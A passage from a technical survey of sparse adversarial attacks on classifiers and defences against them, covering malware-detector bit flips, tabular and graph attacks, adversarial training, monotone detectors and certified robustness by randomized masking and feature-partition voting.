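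Allowing an attacker only to add features can make a classifier much more robust. In the six-bit example, only the second and fifth bits are 0, so the attacker can flip only those two. Flipping both lowers the score from 4.5 to 2, which leaves the prediction unchanged, so a larger budget doesn't help. Two unrestricted flips would change the prediction. If adding features can never lower a detector's score for "malicious", attacks that only add features cannot succeed. The next section covers detectors built on this idea.

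Limiting attacks to adding features did not protect an ordinary network in tests by Al-Dujaili and colleagues. The network missed 8.1 percent of malicious programs before any attack. Bit gradient ascent and both relax-and-round attacks raised the miss rate to 99.7 percent, but bit coordinate ascent raised it only to 41.7 percent. Bit coordinate ascent adds at most one feature in each of its 50 steps, while the others can add many more.

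The definition of bit coordinate ascent may also be partly to blame. The attack ranks all features, including those it isn't allowed to remove. If removing a feature has the largest predicted effect, the attack selects that feature, and the restriction then restores it. The input and its gradient stay the same, so every later step selects the same feature. Ranking only the permitted flips would avoid this.

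### From feature vectors to real objects

These malware results are for attacks on feature vectors, which a program called a feature extractor produces from apps. An altered vector may not correspond to any app. For instance, if two features always occur together, a detector's mistake on a vector with only one of them has no practical consequence. σ-binary's high success rates therefore don't show that an attacker could succeed as often with working apps.

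Jafari and Shameli-Sendi assume that an approximate inverse of the feature extractor can turn altered vectors back into apps, but they test only the vectors. Limits on individual features rule out some impossible changes but don't capture every dependence between features.

The number of changed features can also be a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. Adding one component to an app may change dozens of features, which could exceed a budget of 10 even though it takes less effort than two separate changes within the budget. A detector that withstands every vector in the l0 ball also withstands every real app whose features lie there, but a real attacker may not have to stay inside the ball.

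### Categories in tables

Tables often mix numbers, such as income, with categories, such as occupation. One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature into a group of columns, one per category, with a 1 for the current category and 0 for the rest. Replacing category a with category b therefore flips two bits. Flipping only one would leave the group with no category or with two, so an attacker should rank whole replacements using HotFlip's g_b − g_a, the loss gradient for b's column minus the gradient for a's.

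Attacks designed for images usually ignore these groups. They may also avoid changing categories because of how they measure distance. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) points out that replacing one category with another always produces the same large l2 distance, whereas a number can change slightly. Replacing a category adds a distance of √2, or about 1.41, while moving a number across its entire range of 0 to 1 adds only 1.

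*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang et al., 2025) tested five white-box attacks on 11 datasets, three of which include categorical features. Against neural networks, four of the attacks changed only 0 to 1 percent of the categorical features, while the fifth, PGD, changed about half. On a dataset of electricity prices with seven numerical columns and seven one-hot columns, two of those four attacks changed 99 percent of the numerical features and none of the categorical ones.

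The l2 distance may explain this for two of the four attacks, which search for small l2 changes. The other two move every entry that has a nonzero gradient, so a rate near zero suggests that the categorical entries had no usable gradient in these networks. PGD differs from one of them mainly in its random starting point. A random shift pushes about half of all zeros and ones outside the valid range, and clipping returns them to their original values. The other half are left at fractional values. This would produce a rate of about 50 percent without replacing any categories, although He and colleagues attribute the rate to PGD's projection step. Either way, the benchmark provides little evidence of how well the networks would withstand an attacker who deliberately swaps categories.

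Enforcing valid categories can change the measured robustness in either direction. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a network-intrusion detector based on decision trees. A black-box attack designed for images changed 81.8 percent of its predictions, but some entries that should have been 0 or 1 reached 247,739, and the high rate came largely from such impossible inputs. When they kept only the largest entry in each group after the attack, the rate fell to 42.9 percent. This understated the detector's weakness because the attack's search had not taken the constraint into account. An attack suited to tabular data changed 89.2 percent of predictions with valid categories.

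### Edges in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as bank accounts and the transactions between them. A graph neural network classifies a node, or a whole graph, by combining information along the edges. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge connects nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Adding or deleting an edge flips this bit. In an undirected graph, the edge also appears in row j and column i, so changing one edge flips two entries but usually counts once towards the budget.

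The flip estimate therefore applies directly. To lower the margin, an attacker adds the missing edge with the most negative gradient or deletes the existing edge with the most positive one (*ATEX-CF*, 2026).

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) describes a relax-and-round attack that considers all edges together, with a budget of Δ flips:

1. Give each possible edge a number p between 0 and 1. This number serves as a partial flip during the search and as a flip probability at the end. With p = 0.3, an existing edge gets a weight of 0.7 and a missing edge a weight of 0.3.
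2. Run the network on the weighted graph and use the gradient to update every p.
3. If the numbers add up to more than Δ, replace them with the nearest permitted values whose sum is Δ.
4. Repeat the second and third steps. At the end, flip the Δ edges with the largest p to get one candidate graph.
5. Draw more candidates at random, using the values of p as probabilities. Discard any with more than Δ flips and keep the candidate that works best.

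The fifth step has to check the budget because the third limits only the expected number of flips. Testing several candidates also reduces the risk that one unlucky rounding will make the attack fail. Memory is also a problem, because a graph with 100,000 nodes has about five billion possible edges. A variant of the attack therefore updates a limited random block of edges at a time.

Gradients can mislead an attacker about edge flips for the same reasons they can about pixel changes. *EvA* (2025) therefore proposes an evolutionary search, which doesn't need partial edges.

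The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that a real attacker may have much less freedom than a budget of arbitrary flips allows. Someone laundering money can make new payments but can't delete payments between strangers. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) uses a more restricted attack that redirects existing edges to new nodes. The attack learns a probability of redirecting each edge and a score for each possible new endpoint, then samples several graphs and keeps the one on which the detector performs worst. In an ordinary graph, redirecting an edge deletes one connection and adds another, so, like a category swap, it counts as one action or two flips, depending on the threat model.

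## Training networks to resist sparse changes

The attacks described so far look for mistakes in a finished network. Adversarial training uses them earlier, to produce a network that makes fewer mistakes. If θ stands for the network's weights and L for its classification loss, the goal is

minimise over θ the average over training examples of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner problem and the defender solves the outer one. In practice, each training step attacks a small batch of examples and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples.

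No known method solves the inner problem exactly and quickly for a deep network under any of the usual norms. The l0 ball makes the problem harder because it isn't convex and the attack must choose positions as well as values. The attack therefore needs more steps, and it has to run again for every batch. Random search needs far too many queries to be practical for training. Zhong and Liu trained with 20 Sparse-RS queries per image and got almost no robustness. PGD₀ is fast enough but too weak. A network trained against it classified 56.0 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly when PGD₀ changed 20 pixels, but only 2.4 percent under sparse-AutoAttack, the ensemble of Sparse-PGD and random search.

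### Training against Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu instead train with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD. Their plain version, sAT, minimises the loss on the altered images. A second version, sTRADES, minimises

loss on the original image + β × (difference between the predictions on the original and altered images)

The first term rewards correct answers, the second penalises predictions that change under attack, and β sets the balance.

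Both versions adapt Sparse-PGD to a short run of 20 steps. For each batch, the attack picks the projected or the unprojected gradient at random. With sTRADES, this gave a robust accuracy of 61.7 percent, compared with 41.5 and 39.4 percent when each gradient was used alone. The attack also restarts the mask after 10 unchanged steps instead of three, since frequent restarts would waste much of the short search. Restarting after three lowered robust accuracy to 51.7 percent.

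The training attack also has a larger budget than the test attack. The table gives robust accuracy against 20-pixel changes for sTRADES networks trained with different budgets.

| Training budget in pixels | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

A short attack often picks the wrong pixels, and allowing it to change more pixels partly makes up for this. A random set of 120 pixels has a 12 percent chance of including any given pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 2 percent for a set of 20. Beyond 120 pixels, robust accuracy falls again, perhaps because the altered images become too hard to learn from.

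Networks A and B in the earlier comparison of attacks are probably the sAT and sTRADES networks, since their results match. The sTRADES network was more robust than the sAT network and also more accurate on unaltered images (89.8 percent versus 84.5 percent).

### Why one-step training collapses

Training with 20 attack steps takes more than five hours on CIFAR-10 and about 325 hours on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training with a one-step attack would be much faster, but Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that it reduced robust accuracy to 31.0 percent for sTRADES and to zero for sAT.

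Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network resists the weak training attack very well but has no defence against stronger ones. Under l2 and l-infinity budgets, the usual cause is the size of the perturbations, and the network withstands the full perturbation but fails on a scaled-down copy. Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation on a collapsed sAT network by applying only a fraction of each one-step perturbation.

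| Fraction applied | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

The one-step attack did little damage at any fraction, yet sparse-AutoAttack fooled the network on every image. The two attacks changed almost entirely different pixels, so the one-step attack's main weakness is which pixels it changes. This also explains why several remedies developed for other norms left robust accuracy at zero.

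The network was more accurate on attacked images than on the originals. The attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so its choice of pixels and colours may reveal the label. The network could have learned to use this information, although the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

### A rougher loss surface

Sparse attacks also make the outer problem harder because a tiny change in the weights can sharply change the gradient. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, both equal to 1, and its margin is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with positive weights. An attacker who can set one input to zero removes the larger contribution and leaves a margin of min(w₁, w₂). Training then raises only the smaller weight, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees when that weight overtakes the other. An l-infinity attacker who lowers both inputs by e leaves a margin of (1 − e)(w₁ + w₂), whose gradient is the same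 for all positive weights.

Zhong and colleagues prove a general bound on such jumps. If the weights move from θ₁ to θ₂, the gradient of the adversarial loss changes by at most

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4C

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations for the two sets of weights, and A, B and C depend on how smooth the network is. The first term vanishes as the weights get closer, but the second may not. With the usual CIFAR-10 training budgets, the l2 distance between two permitted perturbations can reach 26.8 for 120 pixels, 6.9 for an l1 budget of 24, 3.5 for an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and 1 for an l2 budget of 0.5.

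The bound permits a rough loss surface but doesn't prove that one exists, so Zhong and colleagues also measured the surface. The loss curved more sharply under l0 training than under the other norms, even with a one-pixel budget. With that budget, the gradients produced by one-step and many-step attacks were 15.8 apart on average, compared with less than 0.001 for the other norms. However, only the l0 training had collapsed, so the collapse may have caused some of the roughness. Stronger evidence comes from 20-step sAT, which normally stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. Without this early stopping, the gradients grew large and training collapsed despite the stronger attack.

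### Smoothing the loss

The remedy of Zhong and colleagues combines two ways of smoothing the loss. The first uses soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes instead of giving all of it to the correct one. This lowers their bound on how quickly the loss changes with the weights. The second is a trade-off loss,

(1 − α) × loss on the original image + α × loss on the altered image

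which multiplies the term B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ by α. A small α gives a smoother loss but puts less weight on robustness.

sTRADES already contains both ideas, because the prediction on the original image serves as a soft label for the altered one. Zhong and colleagues add self-adaptive training, in which the soft label is a running average of the network's earlier predictions. They also add random noise to the training images before the attack. The table gives robust accuracy against 20-pixel changes after one-step training.

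| Addition | sAT | Trade-off loss | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% |
| Noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% |
| Self-adaptive training | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% |
| Both | 43.8% | 39.2% | 63.0% |

Soft labels matter more than the trade-off loss, since training with that loss alone still collapses. But ordinary label smoothing, which gives every image the same small amount of uncertainty, left robust accuracy at zero. The theorem about soft labels also covers ordinary label smoothing, so smoothness is probably not the whole explanation. Labels based on the network's own predictions may help because they differ from image to image.

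The full combination, Fast-LS-l₀, comes close to 20-step training in a fraction of the time.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Time | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with both additions, 20 steps | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l₀, one step | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

The additions lower accuracy on unaltered images by about seven points. The gap between one and 20 steps also depends on the data. It was three points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 12 points on a set of traffic signs.

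### Learning to defeat the training attack

Adversarial training lowers the loss only on the inputs that its attack finds. This loss can fall because the network becomes robust or because the attack becomes worse at finding inputs that fool it, and the loss alone doesn't show which happened. The networks trained against PGD₀ and one-step attacks are extreme cases of the second. The large gap between sAT's results under Sparse-PGD and under random search suggests that training with a 20-step attack doesn't remove the problem.

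Smoothing seems to narrow the gap between gradient-based attacks and random search. A network trained with Fast-LS-l₀ correctly classified 67.2 and 67.7 percent of images under the two versions of Sparse-PGD and 65.4 percent under random search, so the gradient-based attacks were almost as effective.

Training against changes to many pixels does not guarantee robustness to patches either. The sTRADES network was trained against changes of up to 120 pixels, which include every possible 5 × 5 patch. But in tests by Zhong and Liu, it classified only 26.7 percent of images correctly when the attacker could place one such patch. A network trained specifically on these patches reached 55.9 percent. Sparse-PGD presumably finds few compact patches when it can choose any pixels, so the first network was rarely trained on them.

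### Adversarial training on binary features

For binary features, the training attack has to flip bits. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, train Android malware detectors on 1,461,078 such features. Their method uses each batch m times:

1. Apply the current perturbation to the batch, clip every feature to the range from 0 to 1, and update the network's weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. Select k features that the attacker is allowed to change, either at random or by the size of their gradients.
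3. Add 1 or −1 to the perturbation at each selected feature, according to the sign of the gradient.
4. If the perturbation now covers more than k features, reset randomly chosen ones until k remain.

The perturbation carries over from one pass to the next, so the attack gets stronger as the network trains. It can become too strong, and with m = 10 and k of 75 or more, some networks detected less than half of the malware even when it was unaltered.

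The table gives the percentage of malicious apps detected when an attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features. The two adversarially trained networks use m = 2 and select features by gradient.

| Detector | No attack | 25 | 50 | 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| Trained with k = 75 | 81.4 | 31.4 | 17.3 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Trained with k = 100 | 84.2 | 37.7 | 17.6 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
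| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 1.0 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled detection at 25 and 100 changes. Some of this gain may come from flagging more apps overall, since false alarms also rose.

DeepTrust runs two adversarially trained networks in sequence. The first, which is more robust, flags an app if it classifies it as malicious with high confidence. Otherwise the second network can flag the app or, with the help of an anomaly detector, label it benign. Any remaining apps go back to the first network, with a lower threshold. DeepTrust won a 2025 competition in which the runner-up detected 5.4 percent of malware after 100 changes. The attacker could see the system's scores but didn't know its structure. Scores that switch between networks can mislead a step-by-step search, so an attack designed for the sequence might do considerably better.

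### Detectors that are monotone by design

When attackers can only add features, a detector can be immune to them without adversarial training. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) requires that the attacker's changes never lower a feature's value and that the detector's score never fall when a feature's value rises. A neural network meets the second condition if, for example, its weights are all nonnegative and its activation functions are increasing.

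The proof takes two lines. Let φ(P) be the features of a malicious program P, let f be the detector's score and t its threshold, and suppose the attacker turns P into P′:

φ(P′) ≥ φ(P) in every feature, because the changes never lower a feature.
f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ t, because f is monotone and the detector flagged P.

The detector therefore still flags P′, no matter how many features the attacker adds.

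Such a detector can't count any feature as evidence that a program is harmless, which can make it worse at distinguishing malicious programs from harmless ones. Gimenez and colleagues measured this effect on Windows programs, using 40 features chosen because attackers can't easily lower them. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50 percent. Requiring monotonicity reduced the AUC from 89.9 to 69.0 percent for a neural network and from 92.3 to 76.2 percent for boosted decision trees.

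No attack succeeded against either monotone detector, but the ordinary network also withstood every attack, and the ordinary trees withstood 99 percent of them. So most of the practical benefit in this experiment came from the choice of features. The proof still covers stronger attacks than the eight tested, which each had only 60 seconds per program.

The guarantee fails if the attacker can lower a feature. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, includes the proportions of different bytes in a program's text, and an attacker can lower some of these by adding text. With EMBER features, the monotone network withstood attacks on 71.5 percent of programs, compared with 82.0 percent for the ordinary network.

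Combining features can sometimes restore the guarantee. If an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT, a method by Gimenez and colleagues, learns such combinations from examples of attacks and feeds them to a monotone network. It reached an AUC of 93.0 percent on EMBER features and withstood 96.0 percent of attacks. Its guarantee covers only changes that appeared in training, and holds only if none of those changes lowers any of the learned combinations.

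Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector is monotone after a suitable transformation of its features. This result is of limited help because a robust detector's output is already a feature that the attacker can't lower. The result doesn't provide a way to find such features.

### Truncating the sum

Another defence changes how a neuron adds up its inputs. An ordinary neuron multiplies each input by a weight and sums the products, so one extreme input can dominate the total. A truncated neuron sorts the products, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and sums the rest.

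Suppose seven inputs contribute 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, and a positive sum gives the correct class. An attacker then corrupts the third input, changing its contribution from 0.6 to −100.

| | Original | One entry corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 3.0 | −97.6 |
| Truncated sum, k = 1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The truncated neuron discards the −100 and the 0.9, and the sum stays positive. Even the attacker's best choice, corrupting one of the two largest contributions, leaves a sum of 1.4, so no single change can alter the prediction.

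Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) prove in *Robust Classification Under l₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* that after any k changes, the truncated sum differs from the original ordinary sum by at most 8k times the largest absolute value among the original contributions. In the example, this limit is 7.2, which is too loose to guarantee a positive sum. The limit becomes useful when many inputs each contribute a little.

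The theory covers two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with opposite means. Without an attacker, the best classifier is a weighted sum of the inputs. If an attacker can set one input to any value, every such classifier is no better than guessing, but truncation can do much better. Suppose the d inputs are independent and equally informative, and the attacker can change dᵃ of them. For large d, truncation almost completely neutralises the attack if a is below 1/2. If a is above 1/2, the attacker can reduce any classifier to guessing by making the changed inputs carry no information about the class. When a few inputs are much more informative than the rest, it can be better to ignore them, because an attacker would change them first.

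These results apply to very large inputs. With 3,072 equally informative inputs and one change, Delgosha and colleagues' upper bound on the error is about 81 percent, which is higher than the error from guessing. Truncation also helps less when pixel values are bounded, because no single pixel can then contribute −100.

In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) build truncation into the first layer of a neural network so that corrupted inputs have less effect on later layers. They combine it with adversarial training based on Sparse-RS, a random-search attack. The attack is too slow to run on every batch, so they add its adversarial examples to the training set and replace them only every few epochs. On MNIST and CIFAR, the combination was substantially more robust than adversarial training alone. However, they also used Sparse-RS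 to measure robust accuracy, so the network may have partly learned to defeat this particular attack.

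## Certificates from random masking and voting

Adversarial training provides no certificates of robustness. Two related methods do, by classifying many small parts of the input separately and taking a vote. Changing a few positions can affect only some of the votes, so the attacker cannot change the result if the majority is large enough. The proof applies to the voting classifier as a whole. Proving that an unmodified network is robust requires other techniques, which a later section describes.

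### Hiding most of the input

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, build a classifier that works as follows:

1. Pick s of the input's d positions at random and hide the rest.
2. Classify the result with a network trained on inputs with the same number of visible positions.
3. Repeat this many times and return the class with the most votes.

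The input encoding must distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. For greyscale images, Levine and Feizi represent a pixel of brightness v as the pair (v, 1 − v) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0).

To derive the certificate, suppose an attacker changes r positions, and compare the original and altered inputs under the same random mask. If the mask hides every changed position, the two masked copies are identical, so the network gives them the same class. Only the other copies can change their votes. There are C(d, s) ways to choose s visible positions out of d, and C(d − r, s) of these avoid all the changed positions. The probability that at least one changed position is visible is therefore

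Δ = 1 − C(d − r, s) / C(d, s)

An attack can change any class's share of the votes by at most Δ. If the top class has a share p with p − Δ > 1/2, it keeps its majority after any change to r positions. The bound doesn't depend on the new values, so the same formula works for bits, categories and colours.

For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, 45 of them visible and 8 changed, the ratio is

C(776, 45) / C(784, 45) = (739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.62

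This gives Δ ≈ 0.38, so a vote share above about 0.88 certifies the prediction against changes to eight pixels. The table shows how the required vote share grows with the number of changed pixels.

| Changed pixels | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0.057 | 0.211 | 0.378 | 0.480 | 0.511 |
| Vote share needed | 0.557 | 0.711 | 0.878 | 0.980 | impossible |

With 45 visible pixels, even a unanimous vote can't certify 12 changes. Showing fewer pixels lowers Δ but makes the digits harder to recognise. Eight changes affect 5 percent of the copies when five pixels are visible and 67 percent when 100 are visible, which is too many for even a unanimous vote to certify. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on the MNIST test set.

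| Visible pixels | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none |
| 25 | 93.1% | 5 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

The median covers all test images and counts a misclassified image as having no certificate. On CIFAR-10, the best median was 7 pixels, with 78.3 percent accuracy, compared with 93.0 percent for the same type of network without masking. On ImageNet, with 1,000 of 50,176 pixels visible, the median was 16 pixels and accuracy fell from 76.2 to 61.0 percent.

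Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with Pointwise, the greedy black-box attack described earlier. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the most robust earlier defence. Two things could explain the gap between 31 and the certified median of 8. The certificate assumes that every copy with a visible changed pixel votes against the correct class, which a real attacker can rarely achieve. Pointwise may also miss smaller changes that would work.

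### Estimating the vote

Nobody can run the network on all C(784, 45) masks, so the vote share has to be estimated from a random sample. A sample share of 0.88 could come from a true share of 0.87, which would be too low to certify robustness to eight changed pixels. The certificate therefore uses a lower confidence limit instead of the sample share. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that this requires an interval with exact coverage, one that contains the true share with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted risk of error.

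The Clopper–Pearson interval is the standard choice for votes. Its lower limit is the true share at which the observed number of votes, or more, would occur with probability α. With α = 0.05, 8,850 votes out of 10,000 give a lower limit of about 0.880, just enough to certify eight pixels. The same proportion from 1,000 votes, 885, gives about 0.867, which certifies only seven.

Levine and Feizi use 1,000 copies to identify the top class and 10,000 new ones to set a lower limit on its share. Reusing the same copies would bias the estimate upwards, because a class can rank first partly by luck. For each image, there is a 5 percent risk that an unlucky sample makes the lower limit too high, regardless of the attacker's effort. Among 1,000 images, up to 50 lower limits could therefore be too high on average. A stricter test with 100,000 copies and a risk of 0.1 percent left the median radii on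 MNIST and ImageNet unchanged.

The certificate applies to the vote over all possible masks, but in practice the classifier estimates that vote from a sample of masks. It abstains when the two leading classes are too close for the sample to show which one leads.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary and gives an optimal version that uses extra randomness. It also proposes confidence sequences, which remain valid when sampling stops early, so an easy image needs fewer copies.

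### Counting the votes for other classes

The majority rule treats all the votes against the top class as if they went to a single rival. A more precise rule compares the top share p₁ with the second-highest share p₂ and requires

p₁ − Δ > p₂ + Δ

If the top class has 85 percent of the votes and no rival has more than 5 percent, this rule certifies eight pixels in the MNIST example, because the top class keeps at least 47.2 percent and no rival can exceed 42.8 percent. The majority rule fails because 47.2 percent is less than half.

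The second rule needs confidence limits for every class at once. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) divides the risk α equally among the classes. It measures certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. With a budget of five pixels, using limits for every class raised certified accuracy from 61.0 to 63.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6 to 60.8 percent on ImageNet.

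Jia and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio argument, explained in the next section, to prove that the bounds on the vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger radius. For any larger number of changes, some network consistent with the same bounds would lose its majority or tie. Their version of the rule also uses the fact that every true share is a multiple of 1/C(d, s), but this made a negligible difference in their tests.

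Many applications return several likely labels, so Jia and colleagues also certify that the correct label stays among the top few. Suppose the correct label has 65 percent of the votes, its three closest rivals have 15, 10 and 5 percent, and Δ is 0.378. The correct label keeps at least 65 − 37.8 = 27.2 percent. An attacker must raise all three rivals above it to push it out of the top three. The rivals can reach at most 30 + 37.8 = 67.8 percent together, so the weakest of them can have at most a third of that, or 22.6 percent. The correct label therefore stays in the top three, although it might not stay first. When one rival already has many votes, applying the same argument to only the weaker rivals can give a tighter limit.

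For lists of several labels, the certified radius is at most one position short of the best possible. At five changed pixels, certified top-three accuracy was 78.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 69.2 percent on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues compared this with an l2 certificate based on Gaussian noise, converted to pixel counts, which reached 0.4 and 9.0 percent. Its accuracy is so low because changing five colour pixels can produce an l2 distance of √15, about 3.9, which is far beyond what most l2 certificates cover.

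### Masking each token independently

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyse a mask that hides each token independently with probability β, so the number of visible tokens varies. The mask hides all r changed tokens with probability βʳ, which gives

Δ = 1 − βʳ

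The theorem applies to any classifier output between 0 and 1, averaged over the masks. If the average is p on the original text, it is at least p − (1 − βʳ) after r replacements. For example, with β = 0.9 and two replacements, an average of 0.95 can't fall below 0.76. If p is at most 1 − βʳ, the lower bound is zero or negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Text length doesn't appear in this formula. Otherwise, masking each position independently gives almost the same certificate as keeping a fixed number visible. If each MNIST pixel were hidden with probability 739/784, leaving 45 visible on average, Δ for eight changes would be 0.377 instead of 0.378. As with images, the average is estimated from a sample. Chen and colleagues use a million masked copies and a 99 percent Clopper–Pearson limit for each input.

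They also compare masking with replacing tokens at random. If both methods disturb each token with the same probability β and produce the same average p, random replacement certifies a radius at least as large as masking does, as long as β is at most 1 − 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens. The advantage of random replacement disappears as the vocabulary grows.

The theorem holds p fixed, but p is usually lower with random replacement than with masking. A masked copy marks which positions are genuine, whereas random replacement mixes genuine and false values, so the network makes more mistakes. This explains why Levine and Feizi's median of 8 pixels on MNIST was twice what Lee and colleagues had achieved with random replacement.

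*MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK, an earlier method that hides random words, on sorting news stories by topic. Hiding 90 percent of the words gave 91.1 percent accuracy and a median certified radius of five words. Some of the other reported radii exceed what the worst-case bound allows. With 60 percent of the words hidden, for example, the reported radius is two, but the mask would hide both changed words in only 36 percent of copies. The calculation uses an estimate for one quantity, so these radii are probably not strict guarantees. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random word masking to models that rank texts.

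### One classifier for each group of positions

Voting can also work without random masks. The defender splits the positions into T disjoint groups and trains a separate classifier on each group, so changing one position can corrupt at most one vote.

Suppose 100 classifiers share the 784 pixels of a digit, which gives each one seven or eight pixels. The leading class gets 60 votes, the runner-up gets 30 and other classes get 10. The attacker does the most damage by moving votes from the leader to the runner-up, and each move narrows the gap by two. After 14 moves the leader is ahead by 46 to 44, and after 15 the two are tied. The certified radius is therefore 15 if ties go to the leader and 14 if they go to the runner-up. In general, it is

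⌊(leader's votes − runner-up's votes − b) / 2⌋

where b is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Random masking would certify about as many changes with the same vote. With eight visible pixels and vote shares of 60 and 30 percent, the rule based on the gap between the top two classes also certifies 15 changes, ignoring sampling error. Fixed groups have two other advantages. Their guarantee holds with certainty because the defender counts every vote. Each classifier also always trains on the same few positions, whereas a masked network must handle any random selection.

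*Provable Robustness Against a Union of l₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) calls this method feature partition aggregation (FPA). The FPA guarantee also covers an attacker who tampers with the training data. If a faulty sensor corrupts one feature in every training example and in the test input, it affects only the classifier that uses that feature, so the corruption counts as one change. Randomized ablation trains one network on all the features and has no such guarantee.

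Neighbouring pixels in an image often contain similar information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each group across the image by assigning every T-th pixel to the same group. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups. For tables, whose columns have no natural order, random groups worked about as well.

A second round of voting can increase the radius. In the 60 to 30 vote, ten classifiers chose other classes, and the first-round rule ignores how they score the top two. In a run-off, every classifier votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. If those ten vote for the leader, the result is 70 to 30, and an attacker has to change 20 votes to force a tie. The certificate must also account for attacks that bring a different class into the run-off or knock the leader out in the first round, and it uses the smallest number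 of changes needed for any of these attacks. The run-off raised the median radius from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

### Accuracy, radius and cost

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with randomized ablation, which they ran with the improved analysis by Jia and colleagues and 100,000 masked copies per prediction. They tested both methods on the two image collections and on predicting temperatures from weather data and house prices from property data. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 3 °C of the temperature or 15 percent of the price. The radius is the median certified number of pixels or features.

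| Data | Ablation: radius, accuracy | FPA: accuracy at that radius | FPA: best radius, accuracy | Time per prediction, ablation | Time per prediction, FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10, 64.7% | 75.0% | 13, 62.4% | 5.4 s | 7.3 ms |
| MNIST | 10, 93.1% | 96.1% | 12, 87.2% | 0.68 s | 2.9 ms |
| Weather | 1, 75.2% | 85.3% | 4, 76.1% | 0.31 s | 0.10 ms |
| House prices | 1, 67.2% | 84.6% | 3, 65.5% | 0.38 s | 0.35 ms |

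At equal radius, FPA was more accurate than ablation on all four datasets. Moving to its largest radii lowered FPA's accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points, which left it slightly ahead of ablation on the weather data and behind on the other three datasets. On the two tabular datasets, some of FPA's advantage came from boosted decision trees, which work with fixed groups but not with ablation. FPA still did better there when both methods used linear models.

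FPA certifies predictions faster than ablation mostly because it needs fewer network evaluations. On a CIFAR-10 image, FPA runs 115 small networks, each of which receives about nine pixels, while ablation runs one larger network 100,000 times. FPA took about ten times as long as ablation to train on the images, though the defender can reduce this time by training the classifiers in parallel. On the tabular datasets, FPA trained 18 and 60 times faster than ablation.

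With 180 groups, FPA certified 41.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images against any change to 24 pixels, compared with 37.3 percent for ablation. The earlier patch experiment suggests that the sTRADES network's true robust accuracy is below 47 percent with 20 changed pixels, although that network is much more accurate on unaltered images.

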